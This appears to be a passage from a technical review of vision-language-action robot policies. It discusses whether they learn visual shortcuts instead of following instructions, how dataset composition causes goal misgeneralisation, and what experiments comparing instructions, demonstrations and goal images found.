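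$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{VLA}} \le \mathcal{L}_{\text{VA}} \le \mathcal{L}_{\text{VLA}} + \varepsilon$$

In the 99% kitchen, ignoring the instruction costs at most 0.08 bits on average.

Xu's group assumes that $\varepsilon$ is small in most robot data, because one instruction covers many camera frames and similar frames rarely carry different instructions. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, an earlier paper from the same group (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), stressed the number of frames per instruction, but the argument depends on how rarely similar frames carry different instructions. A dataset with ten tasks in one scene also has many frames per instruction, yet its opening frames don't show which task the robot was given.

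There is some evidence of how much worse a model fits real recordings when it ignores instructions. On BridgeData V2 and Fractal, two large collections of robot demonstrations, Lian and colleagues' model reached a training loss of 0.13 without instructions and 0.08 with them. They call these figures comparable, although the first is about 60% higher. The loss is a squared error, so neither figure converts directly into bits.

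### Instructions as lookup keys

A policy that needs the instruction may still neglect the scene. Narrow data permits this failure, called instruction-action binding, just as it permits a vision shortcut. In LIBERO Goal, the objects are always in nearly the same places, so a policy could respond to "put the bowl on the plate" with one familiar reaching movement. The earlier bound applies with the roles of the scene and instruction exchanged. If $a$ now stands for the family of movements, then $I(s; a \mid \ell) \le H(a \mid \ell)$, so when the instruction determines the movement, the scene adds almost no information about it.

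Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, work this out for flow matching, the technique with which π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T-N1.7 turn random noise into actions. Each training step takes a recorded sequence of actions $a$ and a sequence of random numbers $a_0$, and mixes them in a proportion $t$ between 0 and 1:

$$a_t = (1-t)\,a_0 + t\,a$$

The direction from the noise to the recording is $a - a_0$. The network receives the mixture, the value of $t$, the scene and the instruction, and outputs an estimate of this direction, $v_\theta$. Its loss is the average squared error:

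$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FM}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert v_\theta(a_t, t \mid s, \ell) - (a - a_0)\rVert^2\,\right]$$

When several answers are possible, their mean gives the smallest average squared error. The best possible network therefore outputs

$$v^*(a_t, t \mid s, \ell) = \mathbb{E}\left[a - a_0 \mid a_t, t, s, \ell\right]$$

Now let $k(\ell)$ be the lookup key, meaning whichever training instruction the current one most resembles. If the key almost determines the recorded movement, knowing the scene as well barely changes the mean:

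$$v^*(a_t, t \mid s, \ell) \approx \mathbb{E}\left[a - a_0 \mid k(\ell), a_t, t\right]$$

A network that uses only the key can therefore come close to the lowest possible loss. Chen and colleagues conclude that when the instruction predicts the movement in this way, the objective alone doesn't make a policy use the scene to determine its action.

The approximation is accurate only to the extent that its condition holds. If the plate shifts by a few centimetres between demonstrations, the key does not determine that part of the movement, so the network has to work it out from the camera images. A policy can therefore adjust its aim as it moves and still have chosen the wrong movement. Chen and colleagues report this pattern in their tests.

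The table lists what a policy could neglect when choosing a movement, at little cost in training.

| Training data | What the policy could neglect |
|---|---|
| Each task has its own scene, with a fixed layout | Either the instruction or the scene, but not both |
| Several tasks share one fixed layout | The scene |
| One task, recorded in several layouts | The instruction |
| Several tasks, each recorded in the same several layouts | Neither |

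Lian and colleagues recommend that people collecting robot data prioritise ambiguous scenes, which they consider the fundamental long-term solution. Ambiguous scenes would deal with policies that ignore the instruction. But the scene in LIBERO Goal is highly ambiguous, and a policy can still succeed there by lookup, so the layouts have to vary too.

### Fragmented robot datasets

In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) apply similar reasoning to the large collections used to train general-purpose robots. The largest open one, Open X-Embodiment, has over a million recordings, yet policies trained on it generalise poorly. Xing's group examined 27 of its datasets, which different teams had collected independently, and used pretrained networks to measure how much the opening images and the instructions varied. Each dataset was far less varied than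 ordinary image collections, and the images from different datasets hardly overlapped. Most of the datasets contained fewer than ten distinct tasks, and only 165 of the 182,158 tasks appeared in more than one dataset. The vocabulary is also narrow. *Limited Linguistic Diversity in Embodied AI Datasets* (2026) found just four verbs, "move", "close", "open" and "pick", in all the datasets it compared.

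Pooling robot datasets from different laboratories can create correlations that no single dataset contains. Suppose one laboratory films a robot picking up spoons, with the camera always on the left, and another films a robot picking up cans, with the camera always on the right. In the combined data, the camera angle predicts the object.

Xing and colleagues measure this effect for two datasets of equal size. Let $u$ be something relevant to the task, such as the object named in the instruction, and $v$ something irrelevant, such as the camera angle. They assume that $u$ and $v$ are independent within each dataset and that the two datasets have no objects or angles in common. Knowing the angle then reveals which dataset a recording came from, and this is worth exactly 1 bit of information about the object, so $I(u;v) = 1$. The entropy of the object in the combined data is 1 bit for the choice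 of dataset plus the average entropy within the datasets, $H(u) = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}[H(u_1) + H(u_2)]$. The same holds for the angle. Dividing the mutual information by the average of the two entropies gives a score between 0 and 1:

$$\bar{I}(u,v) = \frac{2\,I(u;v)}{H(u)+H(v)} = \frac{2}{2 + C/2} = \frac{4}{C+4}$$

Here $C = H(u_1)+H(u_2)+H(v_1)+H(v_2)$ is the total variety within the datasets, in bits. If each laboratory uses one object and one angle, then $C = 0$ and the score is 1, a perfect correlation. If each uses four objects and four angles equally often, every entropy is 2 bits, so $C = 8$ and the score is $4/12 = 1/3$.

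The mutual information stays at 1 bit however large $C$ becomes, because any camera angle still reveals the dataset. Variety within the datasets therefore dilutes the false clue, but only overlap between them removes it. The correlation disappears if both laboratories use the same angles equally often. Xing and colleagues also give a bound for partial overlap, but their proof works only if the shared objects and angles are equally common in both datasets. Otherwise the bound can be zero while a strong correlation remains. For example, both laboratories might film both objects from both angles, but the first films almost only spoons from the left and the second almost only cans from the right.

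To test the theory, they used LIBERO's Spatial suite with one of its two bowls removed. One training set paired certain camera angles with certain bowl positions, and another paired different angles with different positions. They then swapped the pairings and tested three policies: a small VLA called MiniVLA, a pretrained π0, and Diffusion Policy, which has no language input. People watched videos of the trials and gave each a shortcut score: 1 if the robot clearly did the task paired with that camera angle in training, 0 if it attempted the right task, and 0.5 if its behaviour was unclear or mixed.

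All three policies relied completely on the shortcut when trained on the narrowest sets. When the camera angles varied more within each set or differed less between sets, the policies first relied less on the shortcut and then began to succeed. Variety helped only when it was independent of the task. When the researchers used ten camera angles instead of two but gave each task its own angle, MiniVLA's success rate on the swapped pairings fell to zero.

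More varied bowl positions helped MiniVLA and π0 but not Diffusion Policy. Xing and colleagues think the likely reason is that Diffusion Policy receives no instructions. If so, language may help a policy find the relevant feature once the data is varied enough. But the networks differ in many other ways, and the researchers deliberately used different settings for each. The test is also weak evidence about goals, because there was only one bowl and one destination. A robot that reached for an empty spot had misjudged where the bowl was, but wasn't necessarily pursuing a different goal.

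An experiment with a real robot arm comes closer to goal misgeneralisation. A tissue bag and a snack bag both lay on the table. The arm put the tissue bag on a plate in 20 demonstrations filmed by the left camera, and the snack bag on a plate in 20 filmed by the right camera. Xing's group further trained π0 on these recordings, then gave it the instruction for each bag with the other camera's view. They also tried two additions to the training data.

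| Training data for π0 | Shortcut score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Each task filmed by one camera | 0.6 | 20% |
| Plus a third object, filmed by both cameras | 0 | 75% |
| Plus artificial images of each task from the other angle | 0.15 | 55% |

The third object is the most informative addition because it only paired each camera view with a second task. The training data still never showed the arm handling the snack bag from the left or the tissue bag from the right. If the two tasks for each view were equally common, the instruction could now add up to 1 bit of information to what the view provided, where before it could add none. The experiment was small, with ten trials per condition, but it changed only the data and kept the form of the goal signal the same.

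Xing and colleagues' most striking example comes from SIMPLER, a simulator with scenes modelled on two of the datasets in Open X-Embodiment. Three policies trained on the full collection received the instruction "put the spoon on the towel", a task from one of these two datasets. All three consistently picked up a Coke can instead, a task found only in the other dataset. This looks like competent pursuit of the wrong goal, but Xing and colleagues present it as an illustration and give no trial count. They also acknowledge that they did not identify which false correlations such policies rely on.

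The composition of the data can matter just as much when a policy receives no goal signal at all. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a robot that had to pull a book from a shelf in one of two ways, depending on whether another book lay on top. In training, each way was mostly paired with one background colour. When tested against the colour paired with horizontal pulling, the robot often pulled horizontally even with a book on top, which then fell. Its success rate rose from 44% to 84% after the researchers identified the demonstrations responsible and rebalanced the data. This error concerns the method more than the goal, but it has the same cause.

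### Whether training finds the shortcut

These arguments show that a shortcut fits the data, but not that training must find it, since a policy that uses both the instruction and the scene fits at least as well. Xu and colleagues argue that gradient descent, which reduces the loss in small steps, favours the vision-only policy because it is simpler, but their bound doesn't prove this.

Xing and colleagues hypothesise another mechanism. In a simple linear model, features that differ more between datasets influence the first steps of training more. In Open X-Embodiment, images differ more between datasets than instructions do, so a network might learn to rely on the images first. However, a linear model that starts from zero is very different from a pretrained VLA.

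A small $\varepsilon$ can also make the instruction seem less important than it is. In CoinRun, placing the coin elsewhere in a few levels made a great difference, which suggests that rare exceptions can have a large effect, at least in reinforcement learning. Averages over frames mislead in a similar way. If one scene allows ten tasks, the arm's direction reveals the task once it has set off, so perhaps only the first tenth of the frames are ambiguous. The average uncertainty is then about 0.33 bits instead of 3.3, but the robot commits itself to a task during those few ambiguous frames.

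Pretraining may determine which of two policies a robot learns when both fit the data almost equally well. A VLA already connects the word "drawer" with pictures of drawers, so using the instruction might take less new learning than memorising the room. Pretraining doesn't guarantee this, since the π0 model that followed the camera angle had extensive pretraining. Xu and colleagues found that policies followed unfamiliar instructions better if the part that produces actions first learned from images and actions alone. Their bound doesn't explain this result, because a policy pretrained that way is itself vision-only and can still gain at most $\varepsilon$ by reading the instruction. The starting point seems to matter in a way that the statistics of the data don't capture.

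Other researchers put more emphasis on the network's design. *DISC* (2026) attributes the problem to processing the instruction and the robot's observations through the same parameters, although the instruction stays fixed during a task while the observations keep changing. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) reports that changing what a policy learns to predict about the future, like using more varied data, can reduce shortcuts. Xing and colleagues did not test such alternatives. Their experiments are good evidence that narrow data encourages the wrong goal, but weaker evidence that only data matters.

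### Goal images and demonstrations as prompts

The mutual-information bound, $I(g; a \mid s) \le H(g \mid s)$, also holds when $g$ is a goal image or a demonstration given as a prompt. When a kitchen has only one task in the training data, no instruction, picture or video can help a policy choose between tasks there. This is why the third view predicts that no goal signal will outperform the others when the data is equal.

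But these signals differ in how much they specify beyond the task. The instruction "put the bowl on the plate" can be identical for every recording of the task. A goal image taken from the end of a recording also shows where on the plate the bowl came to rest, and a video shows the path it took. $H(g \mid s)$ can therefore be large even when the task is certain, and the extra details help to predict the recorded actions. Even in a single-task kitchen, using the goal image improves a policy's predictions, whereas using the instruction improves them very little. Still, if every training image shows the bowl somewhere on the plate, the policy could learn to read the bowl's exact position and fail when given an image of the bowl in a drawer.

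Detailed prompts are also more prone to the lookup problem. A demonstration recorded in the same layout as the robot's scene nearly determines the movement, so a policy can copy it without looking for the object. The robot that Li and colleagues trained on closely matched videos did much the same, reaching for where the object had been in the video. To avoid this, it needed training pairs in which the video and the scene differed, whereas a language-conditioned policy needs the same instruction in different layouts. A comparison that trains every policy on the same recordings may therefore favour whichever goal signal a policy has to use to fit those recordings.

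## Direct comparisons of instructions, demonstrations and goal images

Researchers can compare instructions, demonstrations and goal images directly by training several policies on the same robot recordings, giving each policy its goal in a different one of these forms, and seeing which does what the person wanted. If language conveys goals best, the policy given instructions should pick the right object and destination most often. If showing the goal works better, the policies given demonstrations or goal images should do so more often. If the training data matters most, all the policies should make similar choices.

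A success rate alone can't test these predictions, because it also depends on how well the robot moves. A fair test has to measure the robot's choice of goal separately, and the signals it compares have to carry the same information about the goal. A photograph of a can standing by the sink specifies a position that the instruction "place can upright" leaves out, so a robot given the photograph has an advantage if the graders care about position. None of the experiments below fully meets both conditions, but their details often explain why one signal beat another.

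*Using Both Demonstrations and Language Instructions to Efficiently Learn Robotic Tasks* (Yu and Mooney, 2022) compared instructions with demonstrations in a simulator. *BC-Z* (Jang, Irpan and colleagues, 2022) used real robots to compare instructions with videos of people. *RT-Sketch* (Sundaresan, Vuong and colleagues, 2024) added goal images and hand-drawn sketches of the finished scene. The table also includes tests of RT-Trajectory (Gu and colleagues), whose sketches show the gripper's path, and of Vid2Robot (Jain and colleagues), which compared only video prompts. Most of these policies used much smaller networks than current VLAs, so the absolute scores are out of date. Percentages are success rates, and distances in pixels show how far objects ended up from their correct positions.

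| Experiment | New at test | Trials per signal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and Mooney, 102 tasks | Objects, colours and shapes | 6,120 | Instruction 17.1%, demonstration 20.8%, both 25.8% |
| Yu and Mooney, 54 tasks | Colours and shapes only | 3,240 | Instruction 25.4%, demonstration 20.0%, both 31.6% |
| Jang and colleagues | Tasks, mostly with new combinations of objects | 28 tasks, several trials each | Instruction 32%, human video 4% |
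| Sundaresan and colleagues | Five to nine distracting objects | 15 | Goal image 8.0 pixels, sketch 4.8 pixels |
| Sundaresan and colleagues | Ambiguous or unfamiliar instructions | 15 | Instruction 8.0 pixels, sketch 4.5 pixels |
| Gu and colleagues | Seven skills | About 60 | Instruction 17% (RT-1) or 11% (RT-2), goal image 26%, path sketch 50% or, with heights marked, 67% |
| Jain and colleagues | Prompt videos, but not tasks | 72 | Robot video 54.9%, human video 52.8% |

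### Telling, showing or both

Yu and Mooney's method, DeL-TaCo, gives a policy an instruction and a demonstration together. In their simulator, an arm had to put one of three different objects in one of two containers. The instruction identified the target object by its name, colour or shape, and the target container by its colour or position. Fifty ways to identify an object and six to identify a container (red, green, front, back, left and right) made 300 tasks. A program recorded 200 successful demonstrations of each training task.

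The researchers designed these tasks so that a demonstration would be ambiguous. Suppose the demonstration shows a person putting a cup into a red container at the front left, but in the robot's own scene the red container is at the back right and a green one is at the front left. The robot can't tell from the demonstration whether the person wanted the red container or the one at the front left. The instruction makes this clear, but it may describe the object in words that weren't in the policy's training data, while the demonstration shows what the object looks like.

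On new objects, colours and shapes, the policy given one demonstration did slightly better than the policy given instructions. When only the colours and shapes were new, the policy given instructions did better. Yu and Mooney attribute this reversal to extra ambiguity in the demonstrations. A demonstration of "put the blue object in the left bin" might show a blue cup, while the robot's scene contains a blue table. The policy then has to work out that the colour mattered and the shape didn't. In the first test set, nearly half the tasks identified the object by name, and the demonstration showed that same object.

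Part of the reversal is probably also an effect of training data. The demonstration policy scored about the same on both test sets, and the reversal came from the instruction policy, which improved by eight points. Its instructions had become more familiar, because an instruction that named an object also gave its colour and shape, as in "black and white colored, chalice shaped smushed dumbbell". Once all 32 objects were in the training data, the policy had seen every colour and shape word that the tests used. Yu and Mooney also trained more heavily on colour and shape tasks for this test set.

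Neither ordering is very reliable. Yu and Mooney trained each policy from three random starting points, and the results typically varied by two to six points, about as much as the gap between instruction and demonstration. They also averaged the ten best rounds of testing on the test tasks themselves, which somewhat inflates all the scores. There is stronger evidence that combining instructions and demonstrations helps, since the benefit appeared in both test sets.

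The ranking also depended on the networks that encoded the instructions and demonstrations. The main experiment used a small image network trained from scratch and a pretrained text network. Yu and Mooney then replaced both with CLIP, a network pretrained to match photographs with captions, and kept the tasks and robot recordings the same. The ranking reversed, with the demonstration policy falling from 20.8% to 3.5% and the instruction policy only from 17.1% to 14.4%. Yu and Mooney think CLIP couldn't tell the simulated demonstrations apart because it had learned mostly from real photographs.

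These demonstrations were also unusually sparse. In the main experiment, the policy received only the first and last frames of each, at 48 by 48 pixels, which is closer to a goal image than to a video. The demonstration policy also learned from language, because the network was trained to match each demonstration with its instruction. Without this matching, the success rate of the combined policy fell from 25.8% to 10.0%.

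In a further experiment, Yu and Mooney put two identical objects in the scene and wrote instructions that didn't specify which one to use. The demonstration showed the right object but was still ambiguous about the container. The instruction policy now succeeded in 18.4% of trials, the demonstration policy in 27.5% and the combined policy in 30.5%. The demonstration policy's lead over the instruction policy grew from about four percentage points to nine, as one would expect if the missing information mattered more than whether the task was given in words or by demonstration.

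### How much of the failure was a wrong goal

All these scores count only complete successes. The instruction policy scored 17.1% on the first test set, and it probably chose better than chance. With three objects and two containers, a policy that chose at random would succeed in one trial in six, or about 17%, only if it moved perfectly, and the instruction policy's movements were far from perfect. Even a policy that Yu and Mooney trained directly on the test tasks, with a code number for each, succeeded in 69.3% of trials.

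As a rough estimate, if each policy had carried out its choices with that 69.3% reliability, the instruction policy would have chosen the right object and container in about 25% of trials, the demonstration policy in 30% and the combined policy in 37%. The true shares may well be higher, because these policies had never practised with the new objects and probably fumbled more often. Even so, many of the failures could have come from choosing the wrong goal. Recording the first object touched and the container used would have allowed a direct count of these errors.

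Yu and Mooney also estimated how many extra demonstrations an instruction was worth by training the demonstration policy further on the test tasks. With 25 demonstrations per task it reached 24.6%, and with 50 it reached 26.1%, just above the combined policy's 25.8%. They concluded that adding the instruction was worth about 50 demonstrations per task, or around 5,000 in total. This estimate is imprecise because the scores for 25 and 50 differ by less than the variation between training runs. It also doesn't measure how much the instruction clarified the goal, because extra demonstrations both clarify the goal and teach the arm to handle unfamiliar objects.

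### Videos of people as prompts

Instructions showed their clearest advantage over demonstrations in BC-Z. Jang and colleagues collected 25,877 robot demonstrations of 100 tasks, about 125 hours of robot time, and 18,726 videos of people doing the same tasks. They tested the robots on 28 tasks that were not in the training data. One policy received a sentence and the other received the averaged encoding of several human videos. The instruction policy succeeded in 32% of trials and the video policy in 4%. On tasks in the training data, the rates were closer, at 40% and 24%.

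Jang's group measured only success, but they observed that the instruction policy usually moved towards the right objects. Its most common failures came in the last centimetre, when it didn't close the gripper, didn't let go or narrowly missed the target. By that description, most of its failures were in execution. They gave no similar account of the video policy, so we can't tell how much of the 28-point gap came from wrong goals and how much from bad movements.

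The comparison also put video at a disadvantage, because Jang and colleagues trained the video network to reproduce the numerical encoding of the written command. Even a perfect video network would only have given the policy the same input as the sentence did. Yu and Mooney object that this makes it pointless to supply both a video and a sentence. When they trained their own demonstration network this way, the demonstration policy scored 6.7% instead of 20.8%.

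Jang and colleagues had good reason to tie the videos to language. The training tasks used two separate sets of objects, and without the language target, the video encodings fell into two main clusters, one for each set. The network seemed to have learned which objects were visible before learning what the person was doing with them. This is like a vision shortcut, except that the misleading cue is in the goal signal.

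The test results suggest that the language target didn't completely solve the problem. On the four new tasks that used objects from only one set, the published success rates average 48% with instructions and 19% with videos. On the other 24, most of which mixed the two sets, the averages are 29% and 2%. Both policies did worse on this second group, and the video policy almost always failed. It did better than the instruction policy on only one of the 28 tasks, wiping a tray with a sponge.

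Two practical details favour the view that training data matters most. Jang and colleagues found that operators who chose their own tasks tended to pick ones that were easy in the current scene, so the scene began to predict the task. To prevent this, they assigned tasks at random. They also added random noise to the encoded command during training, and report that this was critical to making the policy use the command rather than misleading cues in the camera image. Both problems can arise whether the command is an instruction or a video.

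Two years later, Vid2Robot overcame much of BC-Z's difficulty with human videos. Jain and colleagues trained their policy and a new copy of BC-Z on the same mixture of about 100,000 robot videos and 10,000 human videos. When the prompt showed a robot, the policies did about equally well, with Vid2Robot at 54.9% and BC-Z at 52.6%. When it showed a person, Vid2Robot reached 52.8% and BC-Z only 30.6%. These were familiar tasks in new videos, so the scores aren't comparable with BC-Z's earlier 4%.

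Evaluators also recorded how far each attempt got, which comes closer to measuring whether the policy chose the right goal. Vid2Robot reached the correct object in 78% of trials, about eight percentage points more than BC-Z, and grasped it in 65%, compared with 45% for BC-Z. More than half of its advantage therefore seems to come from better grasping. Both policies sometimes went to a distracting object. With a blank video as the prompt, Vid2Robot succeeded in 23% of trials on three tasks and BC-Z in 5%, so both made substantial use of the video, although Vid2Robot could sometimes succeed from the scene alone.

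Vid2Robot has no matching policy that takes instructions, so it can't show whether video prompts had become as effective as instructions. A shortage of data may partly explain the early gap, since BC-Z had only 125 hours of robot recordings, and video prompts overtook instructions in Skild AI's comparison only as the data grew. Learning to interpret a video may take more data than learning to use a sentence that a pretrained text network has already encoded.

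### Goal images and sketches

A goal image is in some ways easier for a policy to interpret than a video, but it doesn't show which parts of the picture matter. Sundaresan and colleagues trained three policies on the same collection of about 80,000 robot recordings. One was RT-1, an earlier Google model that takes language instructions. The others were versions of RT-1 modified to take a photograph or a sketch of the finished scene. The tests covered six familiar skills in 15 scenes each, and 62 people watched videos of the robot and rated how well it had met the goal.

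The ratings were similar on most of the skills. One exception was "place upright". The policies with visual goals tended to put the can in the right place but leave it lying down. RT-1 usually stood the can up in the wrong place, which satisfied its instruction because the instruction specified only the orientation. The photograph showed both the position and the orientation, but the policy given it acted mainly on the position.

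Raters compared the robot's behaviour with the written instruction to judge whether it had done the right kind of task, and with a picture to judge whether the objects were in the right places. RT-1 never received the positions, so its larger placement errors partly result from unequal information and are weak evidence about whether language led it to the wrong goal.

Distracting objects caused more serious trouble for the goal-image policy. It often picked up the wrong object, put it down and started again. In one trial it took a blue Pepsi can instead of a blue bag of crisps. It kept trying again to match the picture in 67% of trials, compared with 13% for the sketch policy. This is what the over-specification argument predicts, but some of the sketch policy's robustness may have come from its more varied training data. The sketch policy had learned from line drawings, coloured drawings,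 outlines and ordinary photographs, while the goal-image policy had learned from photographs alone.

Sundaresan and colleagues didn't include an instruction policy in the distractor test, so the result doesn't show that language would have done better than a photograph. They compared instructions with sketches in a separate test, where some instructions were ambiguous, such as "move apple near orange" in a scene with several oranges. Any resulting mistake would be a specification error. Other instructions were clear to a person but unlike those RT-1 was trained on. When told to move a bag of crisps to the left, RT-1 tried to open a drawer instead. That looks more like a wrong goal, but the published average combines both kinds of instruction with vaguer ones such as "complete the rainbow".

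RT-Trajectory produced a much larger gap, but its sketches were tested beforehand. For each test scene, Gu and colleagues tried different sketches on a separate copy of the policy and saved the first one that worked, or the last if none did. They then gave the saved sketch to the policies under test. The instruction policies, RT-1 and RT-2, received a short phrase such as "push the chair", with no equivalent search for better wording. The sketch policy's 67% therefore reflects its performance with carefully chosen prompts, while the language policies were scored with ordinary ones.

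The goal images were the final frames of the same saved attempts, so they too showed something the robot had done. The goal-image policy succeeded more often on average than the policies given instructions, but not on every skill. RT-2 succeeded in 33% of trials at placing fruit in an unfamiliar container, compared with 8% for the goal-image policy. The goal-image policy succeeded in 50% of trials at turning an office chair, compared with 17% for RT-1 and none for RT-2. The fruit task depends more on identifying the right objects, and the chair task more on an unfamiliar movement. This fits the distinction between stating a goal and showing a skill, although each comparison uses only about a dozen scenes and measures only success.

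A person can also give the goal in a different form from the one the policy receives. Gu and colleagues had a language model turn written instructions into code that drew the gripper's path. With these sketches, the policy picked up objects in 89% of trials and opened drawers in 60%, both familiar skills.

### Goal images as training labels

Training with goal images can help a robot follow written instructions, even if it is given only the instructions when it is used. *Goal Representations for Instruction Following* (Myers, He and colleagues, 2023) used 7,000 robot recordings with written instructions and 47,000 without, for which later frames served as goal images. Its method, GRIF, trains one policy on both kinds of goal and trains the network to encode an instruction and the matching images similarly.

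Myers and colleagues tested the policies only with language, on 15 new instructions. A standard language-conditioned policy trained only on the labelled recordings failed in every trial, while GRIF succeeded in 60% to 100% of trials on the five tasks in one scene. GRIF's performance dropped sharply when they removed the recordings that had images instead of written labels from its training, but they observed that the robot's handling of objects suffered more than its ability to identify the task. Those recordings seem to have mainly improved how the robot handled objects. GRIF relied on the written labels and CLIP's pretraining to identify the task.

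GRIF also shows that an instruction and a goal image describe slightly different things. "Move the pan to the left" describes a change, while a photograph of the pan on the left shows only the result. GRIF therefore matches each instruction with a picture from the start of the recording and one from the end. A version that used only the final picture failed almost completely. So an experiment that gives one policy a sentence and another a single goal image may give them unequal information, even when both seem to specify the same task.

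### The comparison still missing

No goal signal consistently worked best in these experiments, which is evidence against a general ranking. In DeL-TaCo, whether instructions or demonstrations worked better depended on the test tasks and the networks used to process each signal. Training data alone doesn't explain the results, since policies trained on the same robot recordings sometimes differed greatly. Those differences could come from the form of the signal, the information it left out, or how well a pretrained network could process it. Skild AI's newer comparison doesn't fully separate these explanations, and it didn't measure which goals the robots pursued.

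A decisive experiment would vary the goal signal and the training data separately. In the example kitchen, researchers could train instruction, goal-image and video policies on recordings in which the bowl always goes on the plate, and train a second set on recordings divided between the plate and the drawer. Both sets would also need practice with drawers elsewhere, so that every policy could do the intended task. The researchers could ask people which task each sentence, picture or video called for, and keep only the ones that nobody misread. They would then ask each robot to put the bowl in the drawer and record where it took the bowl, even if it dropped it on the way. If the instruction policy went to the drawer more often than the others even after training on the plate-only recordings, the advantage would come from language. If all three went to the plate after that training and to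 the drawer after training on the mixed recordings, the data would be the better explanation.

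## Whether robots obey instructions that conflict with a familiar scene

Part of that experiment needs only one trained robot. Researchers can put a language-conditioned policy in a familiar scene and ask for something it never did there. In the example kitchen, they would ask the robot to put the bowl in the drawer and check whether it puts the bowl on the plate instead. Several teams have run tests like this since late 2025, and some concluded that robots largely ignore instructions.

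These tests change the instruction given to a trained policy and measure how it responds to the words. They are easy to confuse with tests that compare policies trained with and without instructions, which measure what language adds to demonstrations. The two kinds of test can give opposite impressions. If a kitchen has only one task, a policy trained without instructions will do well there, but this doesn't show that a policy trained with them would ignore a request for the drawer.

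### Training a policy without instructions

Lian and colleagues trained the same kind of VLA on three sets of demonstrations without instructions. The table compares its success rates, in per cent, with those of the ordinary version.

| Test | With instructions | Without instructions |
|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa, 24 tasks | 47.8 | 44.6 |
| LIBERO Spatial | 97.8 | 90.2 |
| LIBERO Object | 98.8 | 99.6 |
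| LIBERO Long | 92.0 | 86.0 |
| LIBERO Goal | 97.4 | 9.8 |
| SimplerEnv, 4 tasks | 55.2 | Near 0 |

RoboCasa is a simulated benchmark, used here for a humanoid robot's tabletop tasks, such as putting a can in a drawer and closing it. Language added only about three percentage points. The recordings varied a lot in appearance but little in task, so the task was usually clear from the camera images. The same was true of three LIBERO suites, where language added zero to eight points.

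The Goal suite is the exception, and it is probably the clearest measurement of what language adds to demonstrations alone. Its ten tasks share one scene, so the policy had no way of knowing which one to do, and it did no better than chance. Poor motor skill can't explain this result, because the same training run produced success rates of 86% or more on the other suites.

However, this benefit came from having some goal signal, which happened to be language. A goal image or a task number would also have distinguished the ten tasks, and Liu and colleagues had found with smaller networks that arbitrary labels worked as well as descriptions. The test also reused the instructions from training, so it measures how much a robot needs to be told which familiar task to do, not whether it would understand an unfamiliar request.

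The SimplerEnv result is harder to interpret. Lian and colleagues trained on real recordings and tested in simulation, on tasks such as putting a carrot on a plate. The policy without instructions fitted the recordings reasonably well but almost never succeeded in simulation. They call this the key evidence that standard VLAs learn a vision shortcut that fails in new surroundings.

But the policy that failed had never received an instruction, so it could not have been ignoring one. The ordinary version, trained with instructions, succeeded in 55.2% of trials. If it had ignored them, it should have failed about as badly as the other policy. More likely, it used language in SimplerEnv and needed to. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, since the paper takes its baseline scores from earlier publications and training details may differ, but those differences are unlikely to explain a 55-point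 gap.

Another test is to delete the instructions from a policy that has always been given them. When Fang's group did this to π0, it did badly in LIBERO Object. Yet Lian and colleagues' policy almost always succeeded there without ever seeing an instruction, so the images must contain enough information to identify the task. A blank instruction may simply disrupt a policy that has always been given one. Replacing the instruction with an ordinary sentence about a different task avoids this problem.

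### Asking for a different task

In February 2026 Fang and colleagues introduced LIBERO-CF (short for "counterfactual"), a set of 50 new tasks in LIBERO's familiar layouts. In 15 tasks the requested objects had previously been only part of the background, and in 10 the requested object differs from the usual one. Another 10 are longer tasks involving new objects, and the remaining 15 involve objects that were not in the robot's LIBERO training. All the tasks are physically possible.

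The researchers recorded grounding and success rates for both the new task and the task the robot had learned in that scene. The table gives the averages over the four groups of tasks, in per cent.

| Model | Touched the named object | Touched the old task's object | Completed the new task | Completed the old task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7 | 83.6 | 0.4 | 78.6 |
| π0 | 28.8 | 63.0 | 9.6 | 45.0 |
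| π0.5 | 30.8 | 65.6 | 13.2 | 60.9 |

The last column is the most informative because it shows that π0.5 competently finished a task nobody had asked for in about three trials out of five. A robot that only struggled with unfamiliar requests would have failed in more varied ways.

Unfamiliar objects don't seem to be the main difficulty. π0.5 touched the named object in 20.7% of trials when the object was new to it, but in only 11.4% of trials where the instruction just named a different object. It did best on the longer tasks, at 51.6%.

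The instruction had some influence on π0.5. Fang and colleagues mapped where its gripper closed in 50 trials under each of several instructions. With the familiar instruction, the grasps clustered tightly around the usual object. With a new instruction, some were at the object it named and others at the usual one. With no instruction, they were mostly around the usual object. The robot seems to have followed its habit more often than the new instruction.

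To test whether the old object was causing the failures, the researchers removed it and repeated the 15 instructions about background objects. Averaged over the three models, the share of trials in which the robot touched the named object rose from 39.0% to 64.4%, and the success rate doubled from 20.0% to 40.0%. π0.5's success rate rose from 24.4% to 54.4%.

The policies and instructions stayed the same, so the improvement must have come from the change to the scene. π0.5 did what it was told in only a quarter of the trials with the old object present, but in more than half once the object was gone. Many of the original failures therefore weren't due to a lack of skill, which fits the definition of goal misgeneralisation.

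The experiment doesn't fully show that the robots followed the instruction once the old object was removed. With fewer objects on the table, a policy that ignored the instruction and reached for whatever remained would also touch the right one more often. Asking for each remaining object in turn would separate the two explanations. Even with the old object gone, OpenVLA-OFT failed to touch the named object in 68% of trials, so the old object wasn't the only problem.

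### The fault in LIBERO-PRO

An earlier benchmark, *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, October 2025), had suggested that the problem was even worse. Zhou and colleagues altered LIBERO's tasks in several ways, including moving the objects, rewording the instruction and changing the task itself, and tested OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5. On "put the bowl on the plate", for example, π0.5 succeeded in 90% of trials with the original instruction, 92% with a reworded one and 2% after the task changed. The other two models scored zero on the changed task. Zhou and colleagues concluded that the models were replaying memorised movements. They also reported that the robots moved almost identically when the instruction was replaced with nonsense.

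Some of these results came from a programming mistake, which Chen and colleagues describe. LIBERO-PRO stores each altered task in a file with the new instruction and the new condition for success. The released code graded the robot by the new condition but took the instruction from the file's name, which gave the original wording. In the kitchen, the robot would be told to put the bowl on the plate, then marked as failing because the bowl wasn't in the drawer. A perfectly obedient robot would score about zero. The benchmark's maintainers have acknowledged the mistake and recommended a fix.

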